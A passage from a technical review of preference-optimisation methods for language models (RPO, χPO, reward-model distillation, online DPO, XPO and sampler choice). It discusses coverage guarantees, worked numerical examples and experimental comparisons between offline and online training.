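| RPO with reference responses, very small η | (0.44, 0.22, 0.33) | 0.64 | −0.50 |
| RPO with preferred responses | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible J | | 0.69 | 0.03 |

RPO with preferred responses is almost optimal if response 3 is bad, but worse than no training if response 3 is good. The other losses leave response 3 at about its reference probability, so their policies fall a little short of the optimum if it is good and much further short if it is bad. The comparisons are identical in both columns, so they can't be used to tell which case holds, and a developer has to decide which mistake would be worse.

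### What the pessimistic guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy's expected reward, excluding the KL penalty, can fall below that of a chosen comparison policy. If η and β both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, the shortfall is at most of order C²/√N. The coverage coefficient C bounds a reward function's error in estimating the comparison policy's advantage over π_base, relative to its error on the sampled pairs.

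If response 3 is missing from the data, an error in its reward affects this advantage in proportion to π(3) − π_base(3). C is therefore finite only for comparison policies that give response 3 exactly as often as π_base does. When the baseline is the preferred responses, these policies never give response 3. The best of them always gives response 1 and has an expected reward of 0.69. RPO approaches this policy as β shrinks, because it makes response 1 more likely than response 2 by a factor of 2^(1/β).

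The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 5, bringing the main term below 1 takes about 750 million comparisons, even if C and the term for the complexity of the reward model are both 1. Swapping the order of the game also requires a condition that linear reward models satisfy but neural networks of fixed size generally don't.

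In experiments on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Liu and colleagues found that RPO did better than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Guo and colleagues object that an added supervised signal may work against the purpose of preference training. Imitating the preferred responses only makes sense if they are good, and in many pairs the preferred response is only the less bad one. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, removing pairs with similar responses worked better than adding a supervised term.

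*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) extends the idea of a game to tasks with many steps. Earlier pessimistic algorithms searched over every reward function consistent with the data, which is impractical for neural networks. The paper's algorithm, APPO, first fits a reward model to the votes. It then alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the reward to make that policy look worse than the one that collected the data.

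APPO uses a penalty to keep the adjusted reward close to the fitted one on the recorded behaviour. Kang and Oh prove that the number of samples it needs depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy. APPO performed about as well as existing methods on continuous control tasks, but they did not test it on language models.

### A penalty that grows faster than KL

A stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy can also produce pessimism. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. KL averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself. The earlier policy gives, 10% of the time, a response that the reference policy gives once in 500,000. Its KL divergence is about 0.99, but its average ratio is about 5,000.

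The resulting method, χPO, is a small change to DPO. In the implicit reward, it replaces log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) with

π(y)/π_ref(y) + log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

The extra term makes large ratios much harder to reach. At least one response must have a ratio of 1 or less, since both policies' probabilities sum to 1. So if rewards differ by at most D, no ratio in the optimal policy can exceed 1 + D/β. For D = 2 and β = 0.1, this limit is 21, compared with about 485 million under the KL penalty alone.

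This solves the earlier problem of the overrated one-in-160,000 response, which DPO's policy gives almost every time. Under χPO, the same error multiplies the response's probability by only about 18, to roughly 0.01%.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy π for which the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over y ∼ π is moderate, when the compared responses come from π_ref. Other policies don't need to be covered. The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the optimum for the new penalty. Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty can't provide this kind of guarantee.

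That optimum differs from π\*. In the running example with full coverage and β = 1, it is about (0.35, 0.24, 0.42), while π\* is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). The difference is acceptable for Huang and colleagues because they measure success by expected reward and reduce β as the amount of data grows.

χPO also doesn't help with a response that π_ref can produce but μ never does. If raters compare only responses 1 and 2, then (0.57, 0.43, 0) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) both minimise its population loss. The stronger penalty limits the damage from poorly estimated rewards, but the loss still has no term for response 3.

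### Using a reward model to fill the gap

Fisch and colleagues use a reward model to supply the missing term. They first fit a reward model r̂ to the votes, then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences. The loss for one pair is

( s(y) − s(y′) − ( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) ) )².

This is called reward-model distillation. Because r̂ can score any response, the pairs don't have to be ones that raters compared. If the pairs cover every response that π_ref can produce, and the policy can be any distribution, the loss has only one minimiser, the RLHF optimum for r̂. Unanimous votes also no longer push the policy to an extreme, as long as the scores from r̂ are finite.

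The quality of the distilled policy depends on the accuracy of the scores. In the running example, suppose r̂ has learned the correct difference between responses 1 and 2. If it also happens to give response 3 a score of ln 3, distillation reaches the target policy. If the score is −ln 3 instead, the policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with a J of 0.33. Distillation on the labelled pairs alone would again leave the probability of response 3 undetermined.

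To make the method more robust, Fisch and colleagues use a set of reward models and choose the policy that does best, relative to the reference policy, under the least favourable model. If the set contains both high and low scores for response 3, the safest choice is to leave it at its reference probability, because raising the probability could hurt if the response's reward is low and lowering it could hurt if the reward is high. In the example this gives (4/9, 2/9, 1/3), the same policy as RPO with reference responses.

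This protection requires at least one reward model in the set to be roughly right. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all have the same error on a response missing from those comparisons. If every model in the set scores response 3 too high, the policy will give it too often even under the least favourable model.

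## Does sampling from the current policy close the gap?

Sampling from the current policy closes the gap for responses that the policy gives reasonably often. It doesn't help with a good response that the starting model almost never gives, because raters can't judge a response until it has been produced.

### How online DPO works

Online DPO collects new comparisons during training. Each round has four steps:

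1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, twice each.
2. A person, a reward model or another language model picks the better response in each pair.
3. Training minimises DPO's loss on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. The resulting policy produces the responses for the next round.

Developers often call the method iterative DPO when it uses a few rounds with large batches. In both cases, μ changes with π rather than staying fixed.

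In the running example (rewards ln 2, 0 and ln 3, uniform π_ref, β = 1), one extra round of sampling from the current policy closes the gap. Suppose the first dataset compares only responses 1 and 2, and DPO with free logits has produced the policy (0.45, 0.23, 0.32). About 44% of pairs drawn from this policy compare response 3 with one of the others. Adding these pairs connects the comparison graph, so the target policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) becomes the only minimiser of the population loss.

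New samples also expose a bad response that has become too common. If training had ended at (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) and response 3 were terrible, about 6% of new pairs would compare it with a better one, and the votes would lower its probability. HyPO also samples from the current policy, but those samples are unlabelled, so they can only pull the policy back towards π_ref. The shortfall in J, β·KL(π ‖ π\*), is an average over the policy's own responses, so online DPO gathers votes where errors reduce J most. If training had ended at (2/3, 1/3, 0), however, response 3 would never be sampled again.

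The target stays the same only if π_ref in the loss remains the original reference policy. Some versions replace it with the latest policy after each round. Kim, Bai and colleagues analyse such a version in a simple model with normally distributed responses, where the policy converges to always giving the single best response. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this is a flaw if the aim is π\*. After K perfect rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(K·r(y)/β), as if β had been divided by K. In the running example, three rounds lead to (0.22, 0.03, 0.75), which has a J of 0.53, worse than the untrained reference policy's 0.60.

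### How a round improves coverage

Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, and all its other responses have a reward 0.5 lower. At β = 0.1, the target policy gives the excellent response 60% of the time, so the coverage coefficient is 60.

Among 10,000 pairs from the reference policy, only about 198 compare the excellent response with another one, so the estimated reward difference has a standard error of 0.15. Dividing by β gives a standard error of about 1.5 in the log-odds, so the trained policy typically gives the excellent response between 26% and 87% of the time.

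This is a poor estimate of 60% but a much better sampling distribution than the reference policy. Of the next 10,000 pairs, 2,300 to 5,000 compare the excellent response with another, and the standard error falls to between 0.03 and 0.04. Sampling only from the reference policy would take 117,000 to 253,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy, compared with 20,000 over the two online rounds.

Sampling from the current policy closes the gap only if the first batch is large enough. With 100 pairs instead of 10,000, the excellent response has a 13% chance of never appearing. If it appears in two comparisons, it has a 14% chance of losing both, in which case DPO drives its probability towards zero.

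### The theorems on coverage improvement

Kim, Yun and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They assume that each response y has d known features φ(y), and that the policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(θ·φ(y)), where θ is a list of d weights. The target policy also has this form, with weights θ\* at most a distance R from those of the reference policy. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labels reflect the true preferences.

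They measure coverage by C, the smallest number such that, in every direction, the features' variance under π\* is at most C times their variance under the sampling policy. C never exceeds the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities and can be much smaller. C(R) is the largest C among sampling policies within a distance R of the target. They also assume that the features vary in every direction under π\* and that C(R) grows fairly regularly with R.

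The lower bound, Theorem 2.2, applies to every method that learns from n comparisons sampled from the starting policy. To prove it, Kim, Yun and colleagues construct a starting policy that gives one response almost all the time, and a set of possible targets that are all close to uniform. The comparisons then contain very little information about which target is correct. For at least one of the targets, the expected KL(π\* ‖ π) is at least of order C(R)/n, up to a cap that depends on d. The bound describes the worst case, and a particular offline dataset may be much more informative.

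Theorem 3.2 covers online DPO with K rounds of n new comparisons each. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), then with high probability

KL(π ‖ π\*) ≤ ‖θ − θ\*‖² ≤ the larger of ( a term of order R²/n ) and R²·η^(2K),

where η is a number below 1 that can be made smaller by using larger batches. (The first term also contains logarithms and factors that depend on the features, and assumes that β is about 1/R.) The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Each round brings the policy closer to the target, where coverage is better, so the next round's comparisons are more informative. Multiplying the bound by β gives a bound on the shortfall in J.

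To reduce the error in θ to ε, an offline method may need about C(R)/ε² comparisons. Online DPO needs about R²/ε² or C(R)·log(R/ε), whichever is larger. Ignoring constants and remaining logarithms, with C(R) = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, the offline method may need 10 million comparisons and online DPO 250,000. The paper's introduction gives the online total as C(R)·log(1/ε), which leaves out the R²/ε² term. The exponential improvement therefore applies only to the comparisons needed to make up for poor coverage, and noisy votes still make the total grow as 1/ε².

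Both methods also need an initial batch of about C(R) comparisons before they can learn anything reliable. Kim, Yun and colleagues suggest collecting many comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. They prove that the batches in between can shrink under a slightly stronger assumption about C.

The theorem is more useful for showing how its requirements scale than for choosing a batch size. With 1,000 features and βR = 1, the threshold for n is at least 3 billion times C(R), even under the most favourable assumption about how the features vary. A language model's features also change during training, and the model may not be able to represent π\*. Shi and colleagues found that, with a restricted policy, sampling from the current policy doesn't always close the gap for DPO.

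### Responses the starting model almost never gives

If a response has probability p in each draw, it takes about 3/p draws to see it at least once with 95% probability. For p = 1/10,000, this means 30,000 draws, or 15,000 pairs, for a single prompt. Until the response is sampled, its probability rises only if training on other responses happens to raise it through shared parameters. Once it is sampled, a single appearance provides only one preference label.

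A rarely sampled response can still dominate the target policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β). Suppose β = 0.05, the reference policy gives a response once in 22,000 draws, and its reward is 1 higher than the others'. The target policy gives this response more than 99.99% of the time, but online DPO would need about 66,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound for online DPO. They construct a problem with only two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimal J, where each round is one comparison. The bound is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only 6 at β = 0.05, and the result doesn't apply at the common setting of β = 0.1. The same argument covers iterative and offline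 DPO.

Xie and colleagues call this kind of sampling passive exploration, because nothing in the method encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses.

### Deliberate exploration

Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy is the best one according to the comparisons so far. The second only provides responses that are informative to compare with the main policy's, so it doesn't matter if they are bad.

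To measure how informative a pair is, they assume that rewards are a weighted sum of d features. Let x be the difference between the features of the two responses. For each past comparison, they multiply that comparison's x by its transpose, and they add up these matrices, plus a small multiple of the identity, to get Σ. The uncertainty of a new pair is

√( xᵀ·Σ⁻¹·x ).

Suppose that in the running example each response has its own feature, the added term is the identity matrix, and raters have compared responses 1 and 2 a thousand times. The uncertainty is then 0.03 for another comparison of 1 and 2, and 1.22 for a comparison of 1 and 3. The second policy would favour response 3, because it maximises its uncertainty relative to the main policy. Its KL divergence from the main policy is limited, and the limit is looser when there is more to learn.

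By their Theorem 3, some round of this algorithm produces a main policy within about ε of the optimal J after roughly d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the range of rewards. The initial data don't need to cover the target policy. But the bound is useful only if d is small, and d equals the number of possible responses if every response has its own feature. Nobody has an exact formula for this kind of uncertainty in a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes such as sampling from an earlier checkpoint, changing the sampling temperature or taking the best of several responses. These variants still sample from a distribution close to the current policy.

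Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, avoids computing uncertainty. In each round, the current policy supplies one response and the reference policy supplies another, ỹ. A rater compares them, and training minimises

(DPO loss on all comparisons so far) + α·( sum of log π(ỹ) over the reference responses so far ), with α > 0.

XPO's second term lowers the probability of ordinary responses, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. RPO, the pessimistic method of Liu and colleagues, uses almost the same term with the opposite sign. XPO treats an unsampled response as good until raters have judged it, whereas RPO treats it as bad.

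Suppose that only responses 1 and 2 have been sampled so far in the running example. All policies of the form (2m/3, m/3, 1 − m) minimise DPO's loss. Among these, XPO's extra term keeps decreasing as m shrinks, so it has no minimum unless the implicit rewards are bounded. If they can differ by at most ln 30, a very small α gives the policy (0.06, 0.03, 0.91). Response 3 then appears in most comparisons of the next round. If its reward is ln 3, the votes favour it, and if its reward is −ln 10, training on the votes quickly lowers its probability. Exploration can therefore distinguish these two cases, which changing the loss alone can't do, but it produces some bad responses during training.

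Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how often it can encounter responses whose rewards earlier comparisons failed to predict, not on how well the reference policy covers the target. The guarantee assumes that training minimises XPO's loss exactly. In a real language model, lowering the probability of ordinary text, as XPO does, could mostly promote nonsense, since most unfamiliar token sequences are nonsense. In a small experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without deliberate exploration while using significantly fewer comparisons.

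Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound that seems to contradict XPO's guarantee. Kim, Yun and colleagues say it shows that any learner, online or offline, needs a number of samples roughly equal to the starting policy's coverage of the target. They attribute the same result to Xie et al., but Xie et al.'s proposition covers only versions of DPO without deliberate exploration.

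The two guarantees are compatible because XPO's limits the number of labels, while the bound from Foster and colleagues concerns computation, for algorithms that can get responses only by sampling from a model. Such an algorithm may have to draw 30,000 responses to find one that the base model gives once in 10,000 draws, even if it sends only a few of them to raters. Exploration can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but finding a good response still takes many draws if the base model rarely gives one.

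### Choosing the sampler

Even when every response is easy to reach, the choice of pairs affects how quickly training converges. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies this for gradient descent with exact preferences and a free logit for each response. Its proof for equally weighted pairs assumes that rewards differ by at most 1. After one step of suitable length, every error in the implicit reward differences is below 0.214, and later steps shrink the largest error by at least a constant factor.

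The running example slightly exceeds that reward limit, but the first step still takes the uniform policy to (0.335, 0.176, 0.489), very close to the target. The paper also proposes a sampler that depends on the current policy and roughly squares the error at each step. It draws pairs more often when their implicit rewards are far apart, because the logistic function is flat there and each such pair would otherwise contribute too little to the gradient. After two steps in the running example, the largest error is 0.014 with equal weights and 0.001 with this sampler.

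Another option is to draw K responses, keep the best and have a rater compare it with one more draw. Kim, Bai and colleagues find that this method makes the loss more sharply curved when the policy is far from the best response, which helps training. Close to the best response, the curvature is at least 25% lower than with ordinary sampling, so the method should help more in early rounds than in late ones. They also argue that the method makes the gradient larger, but their proposition gives only an upper limit on the gradient. Under IPO, the method would also change the target, because the two responses no longer come from the same distribution.

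Kim, Yun and colleagues propose drawing half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen before training. They choose the fixed distribution using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, so that no response's features are poorly covered. If each response has its own feature, the fixed distribution samples all responses equally often. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed, roughly d·R²/ε², no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage.

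But computing this distribution requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, and the responses it selects must then be generated. For a language model, this reintroduces the search problem from Foster and colleagues' lower bound. Kim, Yun and colleagues did not test this sampler in their experiments.

### Tang and colleagues' experiments

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether sampling from the current policy helps when raters provide no new votes. They used IPO's loss for both offline and online training on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training used a fixed set of comparisons, while online training used the policy's own responses, labelled by a preference model trained on the same set. They evaluated the results with a separate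 "golden" preference model.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were also higher. This was true even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness, and it persisted in larger models.

They then tested several explanations for the gap, including that online training sees a more diverse set of responses, which they call data coverage. They concluded that neither this nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the gap. Using responses close to those of the starting policy did improve offline training. They found that offline policies were better than online policies at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing responses.

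These results don't refute the coverage theory, because coverage is different from diversity. A diverse dataset can have poor coverage if neither the target nor the trained policy would give its responses. Data close to the starting policy may be less diverse but cover the relevant responses better. The difference between judging responses and writing them also fits the theory, since the offline loss measures accuracy on the dataset's pairs, while J depends on the policy's own responses.

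But the theorem of Kim, Yun and colleagues can't fully explain the gap either. It assumes that each round brings labels from the true preferences, whereas the preference model here had no new information. Song and colleagues' analysis is closer to this experiment, because it shows how a learned reward and the policy's own samples can reduce the coverage a method needs. Using IPO also complicates the comparison, because its target depends on μ, so the online and offline runs had different target policies.

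### Later tests and what they control for

Xiong and colleagues ran a more direct test with DPO, in which a large reward model defined the true reward and supplied all the labels. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 of them and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, so both had the same number of labels. In each new pair, one response came from the current policy and the other from the reference policy.

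The 3-billion-parameter model reached a reward of 2.67 with iterative DPO and 2.15 with offline DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, the rewards were 2.46 and 1.71. Each round also gave a higher reward than the last at the same KL divergence, so J was higher for any β. This is good evidence that sampling from the current policy brings a model closer to the true optimum, although the model is now old.

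Most of that gain was possible without new labels from the true reward. One method reached 2.59 by training a reward model on the offline comparisons and using it to select and label new responses in several stages. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reward models generalise better than policies, which would also help explain Tang and colleagues' results. None of these experiments used the uncertainty rule from Xiong and colleagues' theorem.

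More recent tests point the same way but have weaker controls. In 2025, Kim, Bai and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model over two rounds, but only the preferred responses came from the latest model, and some skills declined. In 2026, Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with a reward model as the rater. They compared three online rounds with three passes over a fixed dataset:

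| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.8 | 63.5 | 53.6 |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.2 | 64.2 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.4 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

Online DPO was about 4 points better at chat but slightly worse on science questions (ARC) and on avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In a summarisation test averaged over five runs with the older Pythia-1.4B, online DPO kept improving for five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off and then declined after its first pass.

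In the summarisation test, offline DPO reused the comparisons from the first online round, so online DPO saw five times as many different comparisons. Part of its advantage may come from having more data. Drawing five new batches from the starting model would show how much of the improvement depends on sampling from the current policy.
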